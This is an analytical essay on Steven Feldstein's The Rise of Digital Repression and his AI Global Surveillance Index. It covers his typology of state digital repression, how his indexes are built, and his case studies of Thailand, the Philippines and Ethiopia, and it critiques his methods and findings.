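# Steven Feldstein's The Rise of Digital Repression and the AI Global Surveillance Index

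## What is digital repression, and why do governments use it?

Steven Feldstein is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. From 2014 to 2017 he was a deputy assistant secretary at the US State Department, working on democracy and human rights. In September 2019 he published the AI Global Surveillance Index, a list of governments with documented AI surveillance systems, in the working paper *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*. His book *The Rise of Digital Repression* came out in April 2021. He updated the index in 2022 and published an essay with Shreya Joshi, *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, in September 2026.

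Feldstein opens the book by recalling how he learned that police in Xinjiang, a region of western China, were collecting DNA from the whole Uighur population, monitoring text messages and watching public squares with facial recognition cameras. He began the book because he wanted to know whether China was exporting these methods, and how they related to other government tactics, such as cutting off the internet or spreading false stories about opponents.

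### What counts as digital repression

By Feldstein's definition, digital repression means using digital technology to watch people, coerce them or manipulate them "in order to deter specific activities or beliefs that challenge the state". He gave this definition from the book in an interview with the United States Institute of Peace, *Digital Technology's Evolving Role in Politics, Protest and Repression* (2021).

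Whether a use of technology counts as digital repression depends mainly on the intent to deter. A camera network that a city uses only to manage traffic is not digital repression, even if the same cameras could be used to track a protester home. Feldstein therefore keeps two datasets. The surveillance index records which governments have AI surveillance tools, regardless of how they use them. The Digital Repression Index (the repression index) scores how much digital repression a government carries out.

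The definition is looser about who does the repressing. Feldstein limits the book to state-led repression, but the state often has helpers. He describes royalist groups in Thailand that publish the profiles of people they accuse of insulting the monarchy and report them to the police, and he counts these groups as partners in the government's programme. The passage is on page 99, which Feldstein (2021) reproduced in a book blog post, *Steven Feldstein's "The Rise of Digital Repression"*. A group doing the same without government ties would presumably fall outside the definition, and an outsider would struggle to tell the two apart. *Domestic Digital Repression and Cyber Peace* offers a rival definition that names the state as the actor and requires the use of technology to be "coercive".

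Feldstein's earlier wording was closer to that. In the 2019 paper, digital repression had to penalise a target as well as deter. The book dropped the penalty and added manipulation, so the definition can include disinformation, since a false story that reaches millions of people penalises nobody in particular. The fit is still imperfect because much propaganda aims to win support and deters people only as a side effect, if at all.

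### The five techniques

The book sorts digital repression into surveillance, censorship, social manipulation and disinformation, internet shutdowns, and targeted persecution of online users.

Surveillance covers phone tapping, spyware and the monitoring of social media, along with AI systems such as facial recognition. In Xinjiang the police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which pools data from cameras, checkpoints, wifi-sniffing devices, bank records and health records. Algorithms search the data for patterns that the authorities consider threatening, and the police detain the people the algorithms flag.

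Censorship means blocking or removing content. China filters traffic at its borders and bans foreign platforms such as Google and Facebook. Nigeria banned Twitter in 2021. Social manipulation and disinformation involve using trolls, bots and fake accounts to distort online discussion without blocking access to it. Under President Rodrigo Duterte, the Philippine government spread false propaganda and harassed critics, mainly on Facebook.

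An internet shutdown can be total, affect only one region or service, or just slow the connection. Cameroon's ruler, Paul Biya, cut off the restive English-speaking regions and left the rest of the country online. Targeted persecution means arresting, detaining or physically attacking people for what they do online. In Thailand, pro-government thugs with pipes beat the activist Anurak Jeantawanicha over Facebook posts about planned protests. Strictly, targeted persecution does not fit the definition of digital repression, because the victim is the one using digital technology and the attacker may not use any.

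The book lists five categories of techniques, which Rød repeats in a review note for the Peace Research Institute Oslo. The appendix to the earlier 2019 paper had a sixth, cyberattacks and hacking, which covered phishing, attacks that flood a website with traffic until it fails, and intrusions that steal information. Feldstein (2020) still counted six in *When it Comes to Digital Authoritarianism, China is a Challenge*.

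Part of the missing cyberattack column clearly belongs under surveillance. Feldstein had already entered spyware there in 2019, so the separate column counted it twice. An attack that knocks an opposition newspaper offline is harder to classify, because it works like censorship but nobody has blocked or deleted anything through official channels. *Targeted Threats, Persistent Practices*, a later conference paper, keeps cyberattacks as a separate technique, which seems the better choice for anyone who wants to track such attacks.

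Feldstein acknowledges that the techniques overlap, but he told E-International Relations in an interview that he groups them separately because each relies on its own set of tools.

If a security service plants spyware on a journalist's phone, reads her messages and arrests her for a post, the spyware is surveillance and the arrest is targeted persecution, so one operation falls under two categories. This overlap causes little trouble unless someone counts each technique as a separate event.

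Paid accounts that flood a hashtag are harder to classify because the act fits two categories. The 2019 table lists "flooding" under censorship, and bots and fake grassroots campaigns under disinformation. Feldstein told USIP that a flood of pro-government posts can distort the truth and drown out critics at the same time. Both uses involve the same tools, so sorting by tool cannot separate them. Gohdes, Koh and Schumann (2025) instead sort by purpose: building support for the incumbent, reducing the threat from existing opponents, and preventing future opposition. Their scheme handles the hashtag case better, but it requires knowing what the government was trying to do.

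Vague cybercrime laws are harder to classify as digital repression because a law is not a technology. The 2019 table nevertheless lists cybercrime and "false news" laws under censorship, and arrests under persecution. A definition that left out laws would miss a great deal of repression. Since 2017, Thailand has added broad offences against public morals, national security and public order, and Feldstein describes a shift there from informal "door knocking" by government agents to formal legal repression. In 2020 he wrote that laws are the main tools for enforcing content restrictions. Such laws can also silence people who are never charged, an effect that lists of arrests or blocked websites don't capture.

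### How the repression index works

The repression index is based on expert judgement. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project, asks country specialists to rate political institutions, and its *Download the data* (2026) offers 531 such indicators in the March 2026 release. A related survey, the Digital Society Project, asks experts about politics on the internet. Feldstein's *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (2026) covers 2004 to 2024 and combines eight of that survey's ratings by factor analysis, a statistical method that estimates one hidden quantity from several measures that tend to move together, giving more weight to the measures that track it closely.

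He built a second score, for digital repression capacity, from four other ratings. Repression is what a government does, and capacity is what it could do if it chose. Sorted by technique, the ratings look like this:

| Technique | What experts rate for repression | What experts rate for capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Government monitoring of social media | None |
| Censorship | Internet filtering; censorship of social media | Ability to filter the internet; ability to regulate online content |
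| Social manipulation and disinformation | False information from the government; false information from parties | None |
| Internet shutdowns | Shutdowns of the internet; shutdowns of social media | Ability to shut down the internet |
| Targeted persecution | Arrests for political content | None |
| Outside the five | None | Cybersecurity capacity |

Only one of the repression index's eight ratings covers surveillance, and it is limited to social media. A government could install facial recognition cameras nationwide or buy spyware for its police without directly changing its repression score, so the two indexes overlap much less than you might expect from their names.

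A higher repression score means more repression, but V-Dem's own ratings often run in the opposite direction. On the internet censorship indicator that CNTI, a media research centre, describes, 0 is the most censored and 3 is unrestricted. The combined score has no natural unit, and Feldstein has changed how he calculates it. *2019 Digital Repression Index* (2020) adjusts three ratings for how many people in a country use social media, and *Digital Repression Index (updated 2021 data)* (2022) adjusts five. The 2026 release's method includes no such adjustment. Scores can therefore be safely compared over time only within one release.

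The newest figures come from Feldstein's 2026 essay with Joshi. The average score across countries rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and the number of countries above the mean rose from 86 to 91. Feldstein and Joshi call the numbers "grim" and link the rise to the spread of AI. This is a change for the worse, but its size is hard to judge. If the scores have the usual spread for this kind of analysis, with a standard deviation near 1, a shift of 0.04 is small. The count of countries depends on which mean is used. If the mean is fixed, five more countries have crossed into heavier repression, but if it is recalculated each year, the count depends on the shape of the distribution and is a poor measure of its level.

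### Regime type

Feldstein compares countries using V-Dem's four regime types. In a closed autocracy, the chief executive faces no election, or none with real competition. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that fall short of democratic standards. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections and basic freedoms of association and expression. A liberal democracy also protects individual rights, and its courts and legislature effectively check the executive.

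For the 2019 surveillance index, Feldstein borrowed these labels but assigned them himself by averaging democracy scores from V-Dem, Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit. He labeled countries averaging below 2.5 closed autocracies and those averaging 8 or above liberal democracies. Venezuela averaged below 2.5, so it counts as a closed autocracy even though it holds multiparty presidential elections.

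Digital repression is strongly linked to regime type. In *Understanding the Incentives Driving Digital Repression* (2023), an essay for the journal Global Policy, Feldstein puts China, Iran and North Korea near the top of the repression index and the democracies of northern Europe near the bottom. The link is less clear for the countries in between. India, a democracy, led the world in internet shutdowns when *The Rise of Digital Repression* appeared. Feldstein finds that democracies that repress online generally prefer disinformation to mass surveillance or website blocking.

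*Digital Authoritarianism*, a preprint that uses the repression index, reports that democracies have greater capacity for digital repression than closed regimes but generally hold back. It also reports that democracies start to behave like autocracies under illiberal leaders. If that is right, democracies hold back for political reasons, and electing an illiberal leader can end that restraint.

Some of the correlation between digital repression and regime type is built into the data, because the measures of both draw on V-Dem's surveys. A country that jails people for their posts will also score lower for freedom of expression on any sensible measure of democracy. Feldstein told USIP that curtailing political liberties, such as by banning parties or restricting academic freedom, is "causally related" to digital repression. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because a threatened ruler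 might resort to both at once.

### Why governments choose the techniques they do

Feldstein's basic explanation for digital repression is that incumbents want to stay in power. That motive is nearly universal, so it cannot explain why one government cuts the internet and another hires trolls. He points to four factors to explain the choice of technique.

The most important factor in a government's use of digital repression is how repressive the country already is. Feldstein told E-International Relations that "bad governments will seek to do bad things" with whatever instruments they can get. Leadership also matters. In the Philippines, Duterte built his rule on distorting online information, and camera surveillance was secondary.

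How much the tools achieve depends on state capacity. China and Russia have disciplined security services that can act on the information the technology provides, and Feldstein argues that it can transform these states' ability to track opponents. Bangladesh and Uganda lack trained people to analyse the information, so the effect is more limited. The remaining factor, technological development, determines which options a government has. When Google resisted censorship, China could nurture domestic companies that would comply. Few other countries have the market or the engineers to do the same.

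Digital control has drawbacks even for a capable and ruthless government. In a book excerpt, *How the Dictator's Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices*, Feldstein describes the "dictator's digital dilemma": rulers want the economic growth and the information about public opinion that an online society brings, but the same openness helps their opponents. Controls that protect the ruler can hurt the economy. Kerr (2023), in *Political and Economic Tradeoffs*, likewise finds that governing the internet is particularly difficult for nondemocratic states.

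The dilemma explains why some governments show restraint. Thailand blocks websites and prosecutes critics but does not shut down the internet, because a shutdown would damage its digitally reliant economy and anger the middle class. Ethiopia's government kept ownership of the telecom company so that it could throttle access when it needed to. Other governments give up on controlling information and flood social media with their own, which avoids scaring off investors. China comes closest to escaping the dilemma. It tolerates a fair amount of online complaint, which lets citizens vent and helps officials see where trouble is developing.

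### Supply or demand?

All of this places the cause of digital repression inside the country, while much of Washington has looked for it abroad. War on the Rocks' *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism* quotes the US defense secretary Mark Esper as saying that China had built a surveillance state and was now "exporting its facial recognition software and systems abroad". In the 2023 essay, Feldstein argues against three common beliefs: that China is the main driver of digital repression, that the supply of technology explains its adoption, and that export controls will stop it.

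Feldstein points out that firms in democracies compete hard with Chinese firms for the same customers, and that companies from Europe, Israel and the United States sell far more spyware than Chinese companies do. He sees little evidence that China has a grand strategy to spread an alternative model of government. The officials he interviewed said they bought Chinese technology because it was cheap.

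Feldstein objects that the wider supply-side explanation, which starts with the seller, has trouble explaining why governments with access to similar tools use them differently. Brazil has a tradition of protecting free expression, so blocking websites would provoke a backlash. Politicians such as former president Jair Bolsonaro turned to disinformation instead.

Still, there is a good case that supply drives the spread of surveillance, and much of the evidence comes from Feldstein himself. Rulers wanted to watch their opponents long before facial recognition existed. If that desire hasn't changed, the arrival of sellers offering products, loans and technical support is a natural explanation for why surveillance spreads when it does. In his 2019 paper, Feldstein reported that Chinese sellers often bring soft loans, and that Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan might not have obtained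 the technology without them. He also cited Wall Street Journal reporters who found that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan officials intercept opponents' communications. Huawei employees encouraged Ugandan security officials to study the company's video surveillance system in Algiers, and Uganda then agreed to buy a similar one for $126 million. In that case, the supplier seems to have created demand. The officials' remark about low prices also partly supports the case for supply, since price is a feature of what sellers offer.

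The disagreement shrinks when each technique is considered separately, as Feldstein did in 2020. He found no discernible Chinese role in internet shutdowns or in the persecution of online users, which governments carry out on their own. He judged China an attractive model for censorship but thought local drivers were more decisive. Surveillance was the exception. He identified 24 countries where Chinese firms appeared to be the main suppliers of AI surveillance, and wrote that many of them could not otherwise get it. So the supply-side explanation is strong for advanced surveillance in poorer states and weak in most other cases. The 2026 essay adds some support for this explanation, though not for China's role in it, by arguing that falling AI costs are bringing these tools within reach of lower-capacity governments.

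Feldstein argues against relying on export controls because general-purpose technology cannot be withdrawn once companies have commercialised it. Almost any government can buy the parts of a filtering or monitoring system on the open market. This argument is convincing for cameras and cloud servers, but less so for spyware, a specialised product with identifiable sellers. His 2020 article cites the campaign group Privacy International, which counted 528 surveillance companies, more than 87 percent of them based in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Democratic governments could act in those countries, and in the same article he urged the United States to push for restrictions on suppliers from both democracies and autocracies. By 2023 he claimed that stringent controls "on their own" would do little, which is compatible with using controls on spyware as one measure among several.

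## What do Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia show, and how was the book reviewed?

Feldstein uses fieldwork in Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia to test his claim that domestic politics drives digital repression. In the book's opening pages, which Princeton Alumni Weekly reprinted, he notes that rigorous case studies of the subject are limited.

### Thailand

Thai authorities control online speech mainly by prosecuting people, particularly under two laws. Section 112 of the Criminal Code, the lèse-majesté law, punishes insults to the monarchy with up to 15 years in prison per offence. The other law is the 2007 Computer Crime Act, which the military government that took power in 2014 revised in 2016. In *The Frontlines of Cyber Repression*, Valeriano (2017) describes the case of a man named Wichai, who was sentenced to 35 years in June 2017 for sharing Facebook posts that insulted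 the monarchy. A month earlier, the authorities had threatened to shut down Facebook unless it removed "inappropriate" posts.

In 2015 the military government also proposed replacing Thailand's 12 internet gateways with a single state-controlled one, which would have made traffic easier to monitor. Business groups, gamers and civil society objected, and late that year the government dropped the plan and updated the Computer Crime Act instead. This is probably the best evidence for Feldstein's view in the Thai case, because the government gave up a technical option over domestic opposition.

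On the book page he reproduced in his blog post, Feldstein describes the Thai government as both lenient and harsh. It blocks some websites, mostly about the monarchy, gambling or pornography, and monitors influential users, but it leaves most people alone. Activists and officials both told him "we are not China". Feldstein also cites reports that the government has trained over 100,000 students as "cyber scouts", partly to watch their peers.

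People the government sees as a threat face much worse. Four men with baseball bats beat the activist Sirawith Seritiwat the evening before a planned pro-democracy rally. Unidentified gunmen in Cambodia abducted Wanchalearm Satsaksit, a critic of the military and the monarchy, and three other activists vanished on a trip to Vietnam. Feldstein presents these attacks as part of the regime's increasingly hard line. His suspicion is reasonable, but it remains an inference because the gunmen are unidentified. It also isn't obvious why an abduction counts as digital repression.

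In his 2019 paper, Feldstein used interviews from that May to ask whether China was behind any of this. An Interior Ministry official told him that the government was thinking more about AI but that "China hasn't offered any AI. It doesn't give AI—Thais have to ask." Somkiat Tangkitvanich, the president of the Thailand Development Research Institute, said that "the idea of a smart city is a joke". A minister had boasted to Somkiat about a smart city in Phuket, where tourists might wear wristbands that let the authorities track and help them, but the project turned out to be free Wi-Fi. Korkit Danchaivichit, a telecoms regulator, said Thailand avoids tying itself to any one foreign power: "We compromise, we negotiate, and we balance."

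Feldstein concludes that outside powers, including the United States and China, have only limited influence on how Thailand represses. The interviews support a narrower claim, that Chinese companies did not seem to be pushing a surveillance programme on the Thai government in 2019, though the surveillance index in the same paper lists Huawei, ZTE and the facial recognition company Megvii among Thailand's suppliers. Thai officials also have an obvious reason to deny depending on a foreign power.

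Prosecution remains the preferred method in Thailand. On 8 April 2025 police arrested Paul Chambers, an American scholar of the country, under the lèse-majesté law and the Computer Crime Act. Jacobin's *Thailand Is Clamping Down on Critics of the Monarchy* reports that a regional army command made the complaint and that a court denied him bail. Prosecutors dropped the case the following month. The arrest fits Feldstein's account well, since the army needed only a law and the police. But if American pressure helped to end the case, outsiders have more influence than Feldstein allows, at least when the defendant is one of their own citizens.

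### The Philippines

In the Philippines, Feldstein studied how an elected president, Rodrigo Duterte, used social media as the country's democracy weakened. Duterte's 2016 campaign mobilised the country's first "troll farms", according to ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore. Katie Harbath, a Facebook executive, called the Philippines "patient zero" of global disinformation because social media played such a large part in that election.

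After Duterte won, his supporters turned the online campaign against critics, opposition leaders and the traditional media, according to the Government of Canada's *From 'likes' to leaders*, which draws on the work of the Philippine news site Rappler. Researchers call this "patriotic trolling", meaning state-sponsored hate and harassment intended to silence people.

Trolling also helped justify physical violence. The UP Diliman Department of Political Science summarises a chapter on disinformation in Philippine elections by two of its members, Aries Arugay and Maria Elize Mendoza. According to the summary, Duterte's rhetoric about security threats served to justify extrajudicial killings and the arrest of dissidents, and paid trolls reinforced that rhetoric online. The same posts could therefore intimidate opponents and persuade other people that the opponents deserved to be punished.

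Meanwhile, Chinese companies were working with Duterte's government to install a safe city system in Manila. If Feldstein is right that surveillance was secondary to disinformation, the system got far more press attention than it deserved. In his interview with USIP, he asked whether the American company Facebook or the Chinese surveillance firms did more to help Duterte repress people, and left the question open.

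Facebook probably mattered more because of its reach. Political Research Associates, an American advocacy group, describes it in a 2025 article as essentially the internet for most Filipinos. Duterte's government did not need to buy a repressive product from Facebook, as it might from Huawei, because the platform was already there, and his opponents could use it too. The case is therefore hard to fit into any theory that separates domestic demand from foreign supply. Duterte had the motive, but he could hardly have run the same campaign in a country where few people used social media.

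Duterte left office in 2022, which gives a rough test of how much the use of disinformation depended on him personally. Global Voices' *Unfreedom Monitor Report* (2023) attributes the victory of his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., to massive disinformation as well as vote buying and fraud, and describes a well-funded disinformation drive under the new president. Showing that trolls were active is much easier than showing that they changed the result. Still, if the use of disinformation survived the change of president, Duterte's leadership explains how it took hold better than why it persists.

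In March 2025, Philippine police arrested Duterte on an International Criminal Court warrant over killings in his campaign against drugs. Years of successful online propaganda did not protect him once he had lost control of the police. This fits Feldstein's warning against treating technology as decisive in itself.

### Ethiopia

Ethiopia's government has used internet shutdowns more than any other in Africa. *Internet shutdowns are increasing dramatically in Africa* (2026), published by the South African news site *Polity*, counts 30 in Ethiopia over ten years. The government times them to coincide with military operations or crackdowns on protests, which prevents live reporting of abuses. For most of that period the state-owned Ethio Telecom was the only internet provider.

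The Ethiopian government also used spyware against journalists and opposition politicians, arrested people for sharing content, and blocked many websites. Shaban (2016), in *Ethiopian gov't 'systematically and illegally' keeping people offline*, reported findings by Amnesty International and OONI, a project that measures internet censorship.

None of this stopped the protests. Feldstein told E-International Relations that opposition groups adapted to shutdowns by using physical networks to pass on information about government abuses. Their pressure eventually led to a change of leadership, and Abiy Ahmed became prime minister in April 2018, promising reform. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Feldstein (2020) cites Ethiopia and Sudan as evidence that shutdowns work immediately but fail to suppress dissent in the medium to long term. Two countries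 where governments fell are weak evidence for that, because a shutdown that helped a ruler survive would be much harder to notice.

Abiy later presided over shutdowns himself. On 22 June 2019 the internet went down across Ethiopia after assassins killed senior military officers and the president of the Amhara region, in what the government called a failed coup. Service returned on 27 June. The Internet Society's *Internet suspended in Ethiopia* records that Ethio Telecom apologised for the interruption but did not explain it.

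War broke out in the northern region of Tigray in November 2020, and a blackout there lasted about two years. In a statement carried in Scoop's *What's Happening In Tigray?*, the campaign group Access Now accused the warring parties of using shutdowns as a weapon of information control. The Star's *Six million silenced* (2022) reports that Gotytom Gebreslase, who won the world marathon title in July 2022, cried when reporters asked whether her family in Tigray was celebrating, and said she hadn't spoken to her parents in months.

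China played a larger part in Ethiopia's digital repression than in Thailand's. The Chinese company ZTE built most of Ethiopia's national telecom network. Feldstein told the commission that China's role had let it shape the government's choices and had included capabilities for surveillance and censorship. But he thought it inaccurate to hold China responsible, because Israeli, Italian and German firms had supplied the government with spyware. The Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, had documented this.

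In Addis Ababa in February 2020, Feldstein asked Tekleberhan Woldearegay about cooperation with China. Tekleberhan is a former director of the Information Network Security Agency, which carries out most of the state's digital repression. He called the idea of secret cooperation "a completely false perception" and said the agency had bought technology from Israel, Italy, Germany, the United States and China. A former security chief is an unreliable source on his own agency's foreign ties, but the Citizen Lab's findings support him on the range of suppliers. With so many suppliers, no single country could have stopped Ethiopia by refusing to sell, though Ethiopia may still have needed at least some of them.

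War and an internet blackout returned to Tigray in September 2026. NetBlocks, which monitors internet traffic, confirmed a disruption on 25 September, according to the Reuters report *Internet disruption seen in war-hit northern Ethiopia, web monitor says* (2026). But this time people had an alternative. Times of Suriname's *Internet restricted after fighting breaks out in Ethiopia*, drawing on the BBC, reports that Ethio Telecom's services were completely down while those of Safaricom, a much smaller private operator, still worked. Tigrayans rushed to buy new SIM cards, according to The Citizen's *Heavy fighting, internet disruption as Ethiopia conflict rages* (2026). Neither of the last two reports establishes who cut the service. If the government did, the episode supports Feldstein's account of a state that shuts down the internet in a crisis, but also suggests that a second operator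 has made shutdowns less effective.

Much of the repression before Ethiopia's election of 1 June 2026 needed no advanced technology. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *‘Under the shadow of fear’* (2026) describes how the news outlet Addis Standard lost its licence in February. In April, men took its managing editor, Million Beyene, from the newsroom and held him at an unknown location for nearly two weeks. Another editor, Bewket Abebe, spent three days in a crowded cell after security men stopped him and searched his phone. These cases support Feldstein's 2020 statement to the commission that repression in Africa remained "a human capital-intensive enterprise".

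### Does domestic politics decide the technique?

Thailand best supports Feldstein's claim. Its government already had a tradition of censorship and laws it could use, and it backed away from a technical alternative when Thais objected.

Ethiopia fits Feldstein's political explanation less well. Politics explains when the government shuts down the internet, but infrastructure explains much of why it chooses shutdowns, because a single state-owned provider makes them so easy. Feldstein can fairly reply that keeping the monopoly was itself a political choice, but if every fact about infrastructure counts as politics, his claim becomes very hard to refute. Abiy's record also weakens the idea that leadership explains repression. He came to power after protests that the old government had tried to suppress with shutdowns, and the shutdowns continued under him.

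The Philippines falls in between, because Duterte chose to rely on trolling but needed a platform that most voters used. A weaker version of the claim holds in all three countries: there is little sign that a foreign government chose the technique. This undermines the idea that China is exporting a complete system of repression, but it does not show that domestic politics matters more than technology in general.

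The way Feldstein chose the countries also limits what readers can conclude from them. He worried that the Thai research would fail, so he planned a visit to the Philippines as a back-up. Both trips went well, and he included both countries in the book. This is an ordinary way to do fieldwork, but it doesn't produce a controlled comparison. The three countries differ in regime type, wealth, internet use and leadership, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one of these.

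All three governments also repress people online. To find out why some governments do this and others don't, Feldstein would have needed to study one that held back despite having similar tools and opponents. The cases can still show how officials make these decisions, and his access to officials was unusually good. In Bangkok, senior policymakers and intelligence officials talked to him at length about why they use digital tools against perceived threats.

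### Advice to civil society

The book's final chapter is about resistance. In his interview with E-International Relations, Feldstein advised civil society groups to experiment, as the Ethiopian opposition did, and to work with outside allies who can press democracies to impose sanctions or publicly criticise repressive governments. In *Steven Feldstein on Winning the Grawemeyer Award for Ideas Improving World Order*, Feldstein (2022) suggested that democracies help protesters in Iran and China with encrypted apps and with VPNs, which route traffic around censorship. He had earlier asked the US Congress to create a dedicated fund for digital rights organisations.

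How useful this is depends on which repression technique activists face. A VPN lets a Thai reader open a blocked website, but it won't protect someone who posts under her own name from prosecution. It also won't stop trolls or work when the whole network is down. The advice to seek foreign pressure is also hard to reconcile with Feldstein's finding that foreign powers have little influence in Thailand.

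Some kinds of experiment can also backfire. Valeriano describes an anonymous Thai group that flooded the government's systems with traffic, which gave the authorities a justification for a crackdown. The Ethiopian example is more encouraging, partly because physical networks don't depend on anything the government can switch off.

### Reviews and the Grawemeyer Award

Reviewers liked the book but valued different parts of it. Rød, a researcher at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, found the typology illuminating and the suggestions for combating repression well informed. He noted that the case studies all concern volatile political environments, so he wondered how digital repression affects stable autocracies and mature democracies. This is a serious gap, because digital repression in a stable autocracy may work by preventing opposition from forming at all, and a researcher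 who studies visible confrontations would miss it.

Rød also saw no clear reason to give AI and big data their own chapter, since governments were already using both for repression. Feldstein had some reason to separate them. In 2020 he told the commission that AI surveillance was still "aspirational for most countries". But the book opens with facial recognition in Xinjiang, so present and future uses were never very clearly separated, and Rød's objection looks stronger now that AI tools have spread further.

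Anita Gohdes, a political scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, reviewed the book for *Perspectives on Politics* in June 2022. She called it the most detailed stocktaking of digital repression to date and "a sheer treasure trove of examples and details", especially for readers who want an introduction. Her praise is for the book as a survey and gives little indication of whether Feldstein's explanation is right. Reyhan Topal, in *The Information Society*, valued the repression, capacity and surveillance indexes as a methodological contribution and a foundation for further research. Both judgements appear as short extracts on the book's page at Carnegie, Feldstein's employer, which selected them to promote the book. They are therefore a poor guide to any reservations the reviewers had. *Ethics & International Affairs* also ran a brief notice in October 2022.

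The same Carnegie page carries four advance endorsements, which deserve less weight than the reviews. They come from Ron Deibert of the Citizen Lab, Steven Livingston of George Washington University, the former US ambassador Sarah Mendelson, and Adrian Shahbaz of Freedom House. Livingston's endorsement misnames Feldstein as "Feldman". Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, whose spyware research Feldstein relies on for Ethiopia, and Shahbaz had commented on drafts of the 2019 paper.

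In December 2022 the book won the University of Louisville's 2023 Grawemeyer Award for Ideas Improving World Order, which carries a $100,000 prize. UofL News quotes the award's director, Rodger Payne, as saying that Feldstein shows how authoritarian governments "are becoming revitalized by the use of digital technology". Feldstein is more cautious, and told E-International Relations that his research had taught him not to be "overly deterministic" about technology.

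## What does the AI Global Surveillance Index measure, and how reliable is it?

For each of the 176 countries in the surveillance index, Feldstein asked whether there was public evidence that the government had AI surveillance systems, and if so, what kind and from which companies. This was a much simpler question than the ones he asked in his case studies.

### How Feldstein built the index

Feldstein started with V-Dem's list of countries, which leaves out states with fewer than 250,000 people. One full-time researcher, helped by volunteers, then searched country by country for news stories, company documents, academic articles and NGO reports. Most of these sources date from 2017 to 2019.

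Feldstein sorted the sources into three tiers of reliability. Major publications such as the *New York Times* and the *Economist* were in the top tier, and the main national media came next. Blogs and other web articles were at the bottom, and he used them only when several other sources backed them up.

The index recorded a country as having one or more of three technologies if the evidence was good enough. A safe city is a city-wide network of cameras and sensors tied to a police command centre. Huawei says the one it built in Nairobi has 1,800 high-definition cameras. Facial recognition compares faces on camera with a database of images. Smart policing is software that analyses large amounts of data to identify suspects or predict crime. One American program, PredPol, makes forecasts for areas as small as 500 by 500 feet. Feldstein left out cloud computing and automated border gates, which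 he treated as supporting technologies.

The ticks are yes-or-no entries, so they don't show how much surveillance a government carries out. Feldstein chose this format because he thought that scoring countries on so little information would mostly add his own bias. As a result, very different countries can look identical. China and France have the same ticks, although China runs the surveillance system in Xinjiang, while the French evidence includes a camera network that Huawei gave to the town of Valenciennes as a showcase.

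The index also does not account for whether surveillance is lawful, so it measures documented capability rather than repression. For example, Mongolia and Lebanon are both in the 2019 index, but Feldstein's 2022 report, *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, gives Mongolia a low repression score (-0.87) and Lebanon a high one (0.98).

Ethiopia, by contrast, has a record of digital repression but isn't in the 2019 surveillance index, or even among the eight countries that Feldstein names as having suggestive but insufficient evidence. The index doesn't cover shutdowns, spyware or arrests.

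### What Feldstein found in 2019

Feldstein found AI surveillance in 75 countries, or 43 percent of the total. Facial recognition was the most common technology, with 64 countries, followed by safe cities with 56 and smart policing with 52. (Elsewhere in the paper he gives 53 for smart policing.)

Chinese companies supplied 63 of the 75 countries, and Huawei alone supplied 50. The largest non-Chinese supplier was Japan's NEC, with 14. American companies were present in 32 countries, led by IBM with 11, Palantir with 9 and Cisco with 6. The count of 63 includes China itself, so Chinese companies had at most 62 foreign markets. One of those is Hong Kong, which the index lists separately from China.

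These groups overlap heavily. Since 63 and 32 add up to 95, at least 20 of the 75 countries must have had both Chinese and American technology. Saudi Arabia's suppliers, for example, include Huawei, Hikvision, IBM and NEC.

Adoption of AI surveillance was highest among liberal democracies, at 51 percent, and lowest among closed autocracies, at 37 percent. Electoral democracies and electoral autocracies were both at 41 percent. Feldstein concluded that regime type is a poor predictor of which governments adopt the technology. He thought military spending was a better predictor, because 40 of the 50 biggest military spenders had AI surveillance.

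### The 2022 update

The updated dataset, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, covers 179 countries, and Feldstein (2022) found AI surveillance in 97 of them. He added a category for social media surveillance, which he found in 38 countries. The other three categories all grew, with facial recognition reaching 78 countries, smart policing 69 and safe cities 64.

Of the 97 countries, 52 (54 percent) were democracies, compared with 45 of 75 (60 percent) in the 2019 appendix. Between the two counts, Feldstein switched from his own averaged democracy scores to V-Dem's labels, and India, Malaysia, the Philippines, Serbia and Singapore went from electoral democracies to electoral autocracies. The lower share therefore doesn't mean that autocracies were catching up.

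Feldstein found AI surveillance in 44 (66 percent) of the 67 countries he calls "swing states", meaning weak democracies and hybrid regimes. Subtracting these from the index's totals gives a rate of 47 percent for the other 112 countries. He chose the group partly by his own judgement, so the exact gap isn't very meaningful, but it does suggest that simply comparing democracies with autocracies misses higher use among the regimes in between.

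The June 2022 dataset seems to be the latest edition. It was still the current version in February 2026, when the index's public page, the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, still presented the 2019 edition. The index's evidence is now at least four years old.

### Do liberal democracies really adopt more?

The 2019 paper gives adoption rates by regime type but not the number of countries in each class. Its appendix labels every country in the index, so those totals can be worked out. The last column is our own calculation, which divides the number of countries from each class in the index by Feldstein's percentage for that class.

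| Regime type | Countries in the index | Adoption rate | Implied size of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 20 | 51% | 39 |
| Electoral democracy | 25 | 41% | 61 |
| Electoral autocracy | 20 | 41% | 49 |
| Closed autocracy | 10 | 37% | 27 |

The implied sizes add up to exactly 176, which is good evidence that they are right. They also show that the gap depends on only a few countries. If Feldstein had missed AI surveillance in four closed autocracies, the true figure would be 14 out of 27, or 52 percent, and the gap would disappear.

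It seems quite plausible that Feldstein missed four. His method depends on public documents, and closed autocracies have fewer independent journalists and publish less about what they buy. He acknowledges that governments hide their surveillance capabilities, and Azerbaijan, Belarus and Turkmenistan are on his list of countries with insufficient evidence. He also found it "striking" how many of the safe city case studies on Huawei's website were about Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. These countries may buy many safe city systems, or Huawei may like to advertise its European customers.

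The labels add more uncertainty. The 2019 appendix lists Morocco as an electoral democracy, but Feldstein called it a closed autocracy when he testified to a US congressional commission eight months later. He also counted 13 African countries with advanced surveillance, down from 15 in the appendix, because he no longer included Nigeria and Rwanda. Both countries are unlikely to have dismantled their systems in that time, so he had probably reassessed the evidence. Since two countries in one region can change that easily, a gap of four countries is too small to rely on.

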